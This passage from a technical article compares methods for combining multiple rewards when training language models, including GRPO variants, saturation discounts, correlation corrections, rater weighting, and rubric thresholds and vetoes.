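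| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%.

The 0% is surprising, because leaving out the division doesn't change the exchange rate within a group. In training, that version of GRPO raised the correctness reward about as much as GDPO did, but didn't improve the format reward at all. A likely reason is that leaving out the division changes the balance between groups. When responses differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, those groups count for much less than groups in which correctness varies by several points. The plain sum may therefore have given format too little weight for the model to learn it in 100 training steps.

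### GDPO on mathematics with a length limit

In the mathematics experiments, a response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. They then sampled 16 answers to each test question, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

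| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures. Training greatly shortened the answers but made every model less accurate on AIME. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and was less accurate in four. Its answers exceeded the length limit less often in all 15.

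The training curves suggest how accuracy fell. With both methods, the smallest model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. After roughly 400 steps, correctness with GRPO began to fall again, and the longest responses became much longer.

### Why halving the length weight changed little

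A developer who finds this trade-off unacceptable might lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the 7-billion-parameter model, with the weight on correctness fixed at 1. The share of AIME answers over the limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

Their explanation is that the length limit is much easier to meet than the correctness check, so the model meets it first whatever the weights. Normalisation may add to the effect. Under GRPO, if all 16 responses are wrong and differ only in whether they meet the limit, the length weight cancels when we divide by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.5 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. Under GDPO, the weight multiplies the normalised score and doesn't cancel. But the pressure to meet the limit grows as the share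 of responses that meet it rises above one half, pushing the model towards complete compliance.

Changing the reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to responses that were also correct. Since both original rewards are 0 or 1, this *conditioned* reward is their product. A wrong answer gets nothing, a correct but long one gets the correctness point, and a correct and short one gets both points. This order holds for any positive weights, including those that normalisation sets, so a short wrong answer always scores below a long correct one.

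With the conditioned reward, the model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, with 12.3% of its answers over the length limit. It was more accurate than the untrained model and gave much shorter answers. The model trained with GRPO scored 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. The weights also began to work as intended, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

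Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where a response earned the conditioned length reward only if its program passed all its tests. With two rewards, GDPO's programs passed more tests than GRPO's on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. After they added a third reward, for running without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

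### An independent ablation

*Two is better than one* tests whether to add or normalise rewards first in a different setting, where the model learns without correct answers. One reward measures how many of seven sampled responses agree on the final answer, and the other measures the model's confidence in its own tokens. Adding the rewards before normalising led to lower accuracy than normalising each first, as we might expect from the tenfold imbalance between their gradients.

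Separate normalisation didn't make training stable on its own. The policy still degenerated after about 240 steps, and keeping it stable for the full 340 required a penalty on changes to a selected 2% of tokens. Balancing the scales couldn't correct the underlying problem that a model can be confident and consistent but wrong.

### Lowering the weight of nearly solved objectives

Normalisation keeps a check influential even when the model almost always passes it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SA-MRPO. It measures each signal's *saturation* s, which is where the batch's average reward falls between the lowest possible value (s = 0) and the highest (s = 1). It then multiplies the signal's normalised scores by (1 − s)^γ, where a larger γ discounts nearly solved objectives more heavily. With γ = 0, SA-MRPO is the same as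 GDPO.

The discount can change whether training makes a response more or less probable. Suppose the model gets 95% of the format reward but only 40% of the correctness reward, and one response has normalised scores of 1.5 for format and −1 for correctness. GDPO's total is 0.5, so training would make the response more probable. With the discount (γ = 0.25), the total is −0.17, so training would make it less probable.

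For pass-or-fail checks with very large groups and the same pass rate p on all prompts, setting γ = 0.5 gives a small rise in p a weight of 1/√p, which is 3.16 at p = 0.1 and 1.05 at p = 0.9. This is the slope of 2√p, so training maximises the sum of the square roots of the pass rates. At this setting, SA-MRPO therefore ranks policies by the power mean with an exponent of one half, which lies between the sum and the Nash product.

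SA-MRPO requires the minimum and maximum of each reward scale, information that normalisation had seemed to make unnecessary. These limits are obvious for a check but much less so for a reward model with unbounded scores. The maximum may also be unreachable. If faulty reference answers prevent a model from scoring above 80% on correctness, the formula still counts the last 20% as room for improvement.

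Wang and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a limit of 4,096 tokens, and two or three training runs for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO gave more accurate and shorter responses than GRPO, which supports the results of Liu and colleagues. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were 76% longer. In another set of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 and exceeded the length limit more often in 10. SA-MRPO mostly moves the model to a different compromise between accuracy and length.

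### Correlations and ranks

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of rewards and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of signals, so signals with a large spread dominate the variance. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on units. With two signals, it divides by 2 if they are perfectly correlated and by 1.41 if they are uncorrelated.

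All the responses to a prompt share this divisor, so the rewards still trade off within the group at the same rate as in the plain sum. The divisor changes only how much influence each prompt has. Rescaling one reward still changes the order of the responses, so CorrGRPO is not scale invariant.

The formula also produces enormous advantages when two signals are perfectly negatively correlated but differ in size. Suppose correct responses score 1 for correctness but lose 0.2 for length, and wrong ones score 0 on both. The correlations sum to zero, so the code divides only by the small constant that prevents division by zero.

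CorrGRPO nevertheless did best in a test on programming tasks with seven rewards. The figures are average pass rates over four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO were almost equal at the three smaller sizes. Evidently, the benefit of normalising rewards separately depends on the task. Several of these seven rewards build on each other, since a program can't run unless it compiles and can't pass its tests unless it runs.

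Other methods compute advantages from ranks. RDPO, a 2026 method described by Hu and colleagues, normalises rewards by quantiles, meaning positions in the distribution of scores. It then removes correlations between the signals before adding them, so that similar signals aren't counted twice.

If pass-or-fail checks are converted to plain ranks using the Borda count's scoring, a pass and a fail differ by half the group size, whatever the pass rate. Adding ranks across several checks therefore gives the same order as adding the checks themselves, and the exchange rate between checks no longer shifts as the model learns. But for signals with many values, ranks still magnify noise, since 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 are as far apart in rank as 2, 7 and 12.

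### What better training curves can show

When one method reaches higher values than another on every reward, as GDPO did in tool calling, it has done better at any positive exchange rate between the rewards. A policy that maximises an increasing function of the rewards can't be worse on every reward than another policy the model could have learned. So if GRPO ends up lower on both rewards, it hasn't reached the best policy for its own objective, and the gap is evidence about how well the methods optimise.

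Even a perfect optimiser would only find the best policy for the exchange rate it was given, so its results aren't evidence that the rate is right. At another rate, it would find a policy that was better on one reward and worse on the other, and plotting both rewards doesn't settle which policy to prefer. For example, replacing GDPO's ordinary length reward with the conditioned one raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. That is an improvement if the benefit of one more correct answer outweighs the harm of about 2.6 more answers over the limit.

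Ichihara and colleagues' instruction-following experiment has the same ambiguity. One reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other was highest for answers close to a reference length. With the Llama model, GRPO raised the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left them almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues say that staying close to the untrained model is optimal here because both rewards matter. But that depends on whether a gain of 0.30 on the reward model is worth a loss of 0.05 on length, which the training results don't show.

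It would be fairer to train with each method at many weights and check whether one gives better results throughout. Liu and colleagues did part of this by varying the length weight for both methods, and reported a better trade-off with GDPO in every setting.

Ichihara and colleagues tried to separate the two questions another way, by measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on translation data from 2021, and using these fixed values throughout training. The readability score no longer dominated, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group, though they warn that the statistics differ between datasets, which can make training unstable.

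Fixed scales let the developer see the exchange rate between rewards and change it deliberately. If the code recomputes the scales for every group, the developer can still set weights, but must apply them after normalising, because normalising cancels any weights applied before it.

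## Should every rater or objective count equally?

Developers who combine several signals often give each one a weight of 1. The symmetry axiom can motivate this choice, but it applies only to the values given to the combining rule, so its effect depends on how those values were scaled. Whether symmetry is desirable depends on what each signal represents.

### In a sum, a weight is a change of unit

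In the three-policy example, counting rater 2 double gave the same totals as doubling rater 2's scores. Any sum with positive weights can be turned into an equally weighted sum by changing the units of each rater's scores. Until someone fixes those units, requiring equal weights only prevents us from ignoring a rater or counting one negatively.

Normalisation sets the units that the weights apply to. Rater 1's range is twice rater 2's, so the plain sum is equivalent to normalising by range and then giving rater 1 double weight. The plain sum ranks X first, while equal weights after range normalisation rank Y first. Two developers could each claim to weight the raters equally and still disagree about the winner, because they disagree about whether the distance from worst to best should count the same for both raters.

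The problem is common in practice. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0–100 scale in different ways. If one annotator's scores run from 60 to 80 and another's from 0 to 100, the second can move the average five times as far. A similar problem arises with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model scores one by one. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that even a judge that correctly separates met from unmet criteria can leave a wider gap between them on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.5 to 0.7, the first counts four times as much at equal weights. Rounding each score to "met" or "not met" makes the gaps equal but creates many ties.

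### In a product, exponents don't depend on units

A product expresses priority through exponents. If a is rater 1's share of the exponents, the rule ranks policies by

r₁ᵃ × r₂¹⁻ᵃ.

Changing units doesn't affect this ranking, so the exponents keep their meaning. At a = 1/2, a 1% rise in one rater's reward offsets a fall of about 1% in the other's. At a = 2/3, a 1% rise in rater 1's reward offsets a fall of about 2% in rater 2's.

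| Rater 1's share of the exponents | X (9, 2) | Y (5, 5) | Z (1, 6) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 5 | 5.5 | Z |
| 0.50 | 4.2 | 5 | 2.4 | Y |
| 0.67 | 5.5 | 5 | 1.8 | X |

X overtakes Y when (9/5)ᵃ exceeds (5/2)¹⁻ᵃ, which means a must be greater than log 2.5 / log 4.5, or about 0.61. Doubling rater 2's scores doesn't change this threshold, but adding 10 to them while leaving the zero point at 0 lowers it to 0.28. The raters' zero points therefore have to be agreed even when the exponents are equal.

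When two signals share a fixed number of points, the best split gives each signal a fraction of the points equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the two exponents, whatever the units.

### Equal strength of preference

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives equal weights for a sum from a principle about conflicts between two people. Karni and Weymark first define strength of preference. For each option, they find the gamble between a person's best and worst options that the person considers exactly as good. The option's score is the chance of the best option in that gamble, and the strength of a preference between two options is the difference between their scores. These scores are the range-normalised scores.

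Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite but equally strong preferences between two options and everyone else is indifferent, the options must tie.

X and Z are such a case. Rater 1 prefers X to Z with a strength of 1, and rater 2 prefers Z to X with a strength of 1, so X and Z tie. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of the normalised scores but doesn't determine the weights. The tie requires w₁ × 1 = w₂ × 1, so the weights must be equal. This equally weighted sum is called relative utilitarianism, and it ranks Y first.

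With more people, the proof needs a suitable conflict for every pair of people. In Harsanyi's setting, there are two lotteries for each person such that this person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark create one option by mixing the first person's better lottery half and half with the second person's worse one, and the other option by mixing the first person's worse lottery with the second person's better one. If one person's preference is stronger, they weaken it by moving that person's two lotteries closer together. Unlike Börgers and Choo's derivation, theirs also works for two people.

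The equation w₁ × 1 = w₂ × 1 depends on how we measure strength. If we used gaps in the raw scores instead, rater 1's preference for X over Z would have a strength of 8 and rater 2's opposite preference a strength of 4. The same axiom would then lead to the plain sum. The axiom makes the weights equal under either definition of strength, but the winning policy depends on which definition we use.

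Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a normative judgment. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on ethics, not scientific proof. Their rule treats everyone this way even if some people have much more to gain or lose. They offer three defences of the measure, all of which they call contentious: probabilities are a natural way to express intensity, the scores are easy to compute, and two equally strong claims stay equal when we mix the options.

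They also acknowledge that a new option can change the ranking, as it can with other normalised sums. For example, adding the very bad policy W breaks the tie between X and Z. This is odd for a principle of impartiality, since neither rater's attitude to X or Z has changed.

### What raters are there to do

The moral case for symmetry is that people who must live with a decision have equal standing, so no one's preferences should count for more. How far this applies to raters depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Raters in the evidence role can provide evidence about either a fact or a community's views.

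| Role | Why a rating counts | Whom to choose | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | It predicts the designers' own judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | It is likely to be true | People with relevant knowledge | Error |
| Evidence about a community's views | The rater belongs to the community or knows it well | A representative sample, or good observers | Part of what we want to measure |
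| Authority | The rater represents people entitled to a say | A random or representative group | A dispute to settle fairly |

Raters' equal standing is a reason to weight them equally only when their ratings carry authority. Coyne doubts that an individual annotator has any authority just by being an annotator, but suggests that a group of annotators can acquire it if the group is representative and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. A company that tests raters against its own labels and dismisses those who disagree is using its raters as an extension of its designers, so weighting the remaining raters equally doesn't give the public an equal say.

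The role also affects what a developer should record. If 11 raters each have a 60% chance of being right about a fact and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time, so it makes sense to record the majority's answer. But if 60% of a community finds a joke offensive, the developer should record that percentage, because recording only "offensive" would discard it. Coyne recommends splitting up the rating task and choosing a suitable role for each part.

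A developer who wants raters to represent users may still recruit too many from one group. Suppose half of all users would score the policies as rater 1 does and half as rater 2 does, but 80 of the 100 raters come from the first half. With equal weights on range-normalised scores, X gets 80, Y gets 55 and Z gets 20. To give both halves of users equal influence, the developer has to weight the raters unequally, for example by giving each rater from the first half a weight of 0.625 and each rater from the second a weight of 2.5. The totals then become 50, 62.5 and 50, and Y wins.

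This correction is possible only if the developer knows who gave each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two or more types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that lack annotator information. The sign estimator described earlier avoids this result only by assuming that raters deviate symmetrically from the average. Even with full records, someone has to choose the groups and their weights, both of which Zhong and colleagues take as given.

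### Estimating one truth or balancing interests

Raters also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways raters differ. Whether a developer should give reliable raters more weight depends on whether the raters are estimating the same thing.

Suppose two raters independently estimate the number of errors in a translation. Neither is biased, but the first rater's estimates have a standard error of 1 and the second's have a standard error of 2. The plain average, which treats the raters symmetrically, has a standard error of 1.12, which is worse than using the first rater alone. The best average weights each estimate by its *precision*, one divided by the square of its standard error. This gives weights in the ratio 4 to 1 and a standard error of 0.89.

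Now suppose each number measures how much a policy would benefit the rater who gave it. A developer who wants the largest total benefit has no reason to care less about the second rater's benefit just because it is harder to measure. The developer may still have reason to distrust an extreme score, because the measurement is uncertain. If the second rater's true benefits vary across policies about as much as the errors in the scores do, the best guess of the true benefit is halfway between the reported score and that rater's average.

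The two cases differ in how the second weight should change as the first measurement becomes more accurate. If the first rater's error falls to zero, the second rater's estimate of the translation errors adds nothing, so its weight should also fall to zero. But knowing exactly how much the first person benefits gives us no reason to ignore the second person's benefit.

A developer can't always tell from comparison data which case applies, because the Bradley–Terry unit mixes a rater's reliability with the strength of their preferences. The developer can separate the two by assuming that all raters share one reward function, but must then treat all disagreement between them as error.

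*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) states this assumption explicitly: "A latent true preference exists." Its method estimates the true preferences and each rater's reliability together. Suppose seven raters always prefer brief answers and three always prefer detailed ones. A simple method that assumes each rater has a fixed chance of reporting the true preference would conclude that the seven are always right and the three are always wrong. It would then count a vote from one of the three as evidence for the opposite answer. That could be reasonable if the question were which of two proofs is valid, but on a question of taste it counts the minority's votes against what they actually prefer.

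*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests measuring reliability by whether raters give the same answers at different times, with different wording and in a different order. The three raters who prefer detail would pass these tests, so the method wouldn't count their disagreement as error. The paper then proposes giving inconsistent raters less weight. This is sensible for questions of fact, but people who answer inconsistently because they are tired or new to a subject still have interests. Asking them more questions would clarify what they want, whereas lowering their weight makes their interests count for less.

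### Objectives and how finely we divide them

Fairness doesn't apply to objectives, so the only reasons to treat them symmetrically are that it is convenient or that the developer happens to care about them equally.

Some objectives do stand for people. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies programmes that allocate scarce help, such as health services. A health worker might ask to prioritise low-income and older beneficiaries. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and the paper's system scores how well each one serves each clause of the request. It treats the clauses as voters, and the user chooses whether to maximise the sum, product or minimum of the scores across clauses.

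Equal treatment has some appeal in that example because each clause represents a group of people. But the system also accepts clauses about maximising total benefit or avoiding shifts of benefits between certain groups, and the case for giving each of those one vote is weaker. The number of votes a group gets also depends on wording. A worker who requests priority for "older people" and, separately, for "pensioners" gives much the same group two votes.

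Treating every signal equally can still give one objective more weight than another, most clearly when some signals are exact duplicates. Suppose a developer scores helpfulness once and safety twice, using two identical checks. Safety then gets two thirds of the weight in an equally weighted sum of the three signals, and an exponent of 2 in their product.

In the three-policy example, duplicating rater 1's scores gives totals of 20, 15 and 8 and products of 162, 125 and 6. X now ranks first under both rules. It overtakes Y on the product because rater 1's share of the exponents has risen to 0.67, above the threshold of 0.61 for X to win. Normalisation doesn't help, because it rescales each copy separately. The minimum is unaffected, since repeating a score can't change which score is lowest.

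Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that with uniform weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria can reward the same property repeatedly. If one criterion covers factual correctness and four cover style, a well-written but false answer could score 0.8, while a clumsy but true one could score 0.2.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training so that the model doesn't learn to exploit any one of them. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each is independently omitted 30% of the time, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time. The paper therefore groups criteria with similar wording and omits the whole group together, which raises this to 30%. But when the group is kept, the reward still includes the weight of every copy.

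### Signals that partly overlap

Most overlapping signals aren't exact copies. Ichihara and colleagues give a formula for how strongly each signal correlates with the total after variance normalisation:

(1 + the signal's correlations with the others) / √(number of signals + all correlations between different signals, counting each pair twice).

Giving signals equal weights and equal variances doesn't guarantee that they influence the total equally. Suppose two of three such signals have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first two then each have a correlation of 0.75 with the total, while the third has a correlation of 0.5.

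One correction is to choose weights using the covariances between signals. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) looks for the weights that maximize the total's average relative to its spread. If the three signals in the example have the same average and spread, the weights are 2 : 2 : 3. As the correlation between the first two approaches 1, the ratio approaches 1 : 1 : 2, so the first two together count as one signal.

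This correction can go wrong when the signals are estimates of a common truth. Two careful raters will give similar scores because both notice real differences in quality, and their agreement is a reason for confidence. The second rater is redundant only if the two tend to make the same *errors*, and you can't tell whether they do from the covariance of their scores.

*MatrixReward* (2026) also gives less weight to criteria that correlate with others and more to criteria that vary widely among the current responses. A broken check that returned random numbers would look very informative by that standard. The paper acknowledges that these weights don't measure importance and combines them with importance weights set when someone writes the rubric.

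Another approach removes the overlap between signals before adding them. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) supplements a rubric with a general preference score but keeps only the part of the score that the rubric's criteria can't predict. It then rescales this remainder to a standard size. If the rubric explains 90% of the variance in the preference score, the rescaling multiplies the remainder, including any noise in it, by about 3.2.

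Overlap can also be deliberate. In their programming experiments, Hu and colleagues give 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. Each step requires the one before it, so a program that runs but fails a test earns 0.35 from these four rewards, and one that passes earns 0.95. The purpose of the overlap is to give the model something to learn from before it can solve any problem completely.

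### Priorities, thresholds and vetoes

A developer can give a more important objective a larger weight, but that may not protect it. In *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a model to transcribe images of pages. They normalise four rewards and, to prioritise text, weight them 1.0 for text accuracy, 0.8 for formulas, 0.8 for tables and 0.5 for general structure. But the last three weights add up to 2.1, so together those rewards could outweigh the text reward. A threshold protects text accuracy more strongly, because the other three rewards count only when text accuracy is at least 0.7.

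Rubric designers have found the same weakness in weighted sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by marking some criteria as essential. The reward is 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the ordinary weighted sum.

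A threshold can turn a small error by the judge into a large change in reward, because an essential score of 0.49 removes the whole reward and a score of 0.50 may remove none of it. If only 5% of a model's responses meet a strict threshold, a group of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none that do. All 16 then get a reward of 0, and a method that compares responses within the group learns nothing from that prompt. The threshold also has to be adjusted whenever someone changes the signal's unit or zero point.

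Multiplying two scores can also act as a veto, but it doesn't give either score priority. In the OpenAI method that Yuan and colleagues describe, a safe but completely unhelpful response gets 0, just as an unsafe one does. Swapping the safety and helpfulness scores in the formula would give the same result. Safe refusals can still score well because the definition of helpfulness gives credit for a clear explanation or a safe alternative. A developer who considers an unsafe answer worse than a useless one would need an asymmetric rule to reflect that in the reward.

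Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, compare a veto with an added reward. They train an image generator on human preferences, faithfulness to the prompt, and avoidance of unwanted additions, normalising these signals and giving each a weight of 1. Because the trained model sometimes adds garbled text or makes drawings look like photographs, they build detectors for both faults. In the added-reward version, the model receives extra reward for avoiding the faults. In the veto version, a detected fault cancels any positive preference score, but avoiding the fault adds no reward.

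The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, for each of two sources of the preference reward.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto clearly did better than the added reward, and a second AI judge also preferred the veto. But it didn't beat leaving the detectors out. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences between the first and third rows may be due to chance.

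The choice of when to apply an objective can matter as much as its weight. The rewards in this experiment had equal weights, but the one for avoiding unwanted additions applied only to prompts that a classifier had labelled as strict. Applying it to every prompt lowered the figures from 64.2% to 60.5% and from 58.1% to 52.0%.

### Equal weights when nothing is known

A defender of symmetry can accept all these exceptions and still recommend equal weights to a developer who knows nothing about the signals. If the developer is unsure of the right weights, and swapping the signals would not change that uncertainty, then every signal has the same expected weight. The uncertain weights affect a policy's expected weighted total only through these expected values, so the developer maximises that total by weighting the signals equally.

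The argument works only after someone has chosen the units. It supports the plain sum and X if the developer's uncertainty is symmetric for raw scores, and Y if it is symmetric for range-normalised scores. The uncertainty can't be symmetric for both here, because equal average weights on the raw scores become average weights of 2 to 1 in rater 1's favour after range normalisation.

Under equal weighting, an objective's influence also depends on how the developer divides up the list. Equal weights on "safety" and "helpfulness" give safety half the total weight. If the developer splits safety into "privacy" and "violence", it gets two thirds, although the developer has learned nothing new about its importance.

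Equal weights can still be a practical starting point. Ban and colleagues used them without tuning for two image generators and two preference models, and report that these weights worked consistently. They give no results for other weights, so their experiments don't show that equal weights were best. A developer who relies on equal weights can check whether merging two similar objectives or splitting a broad one changes the top-ranked policy.
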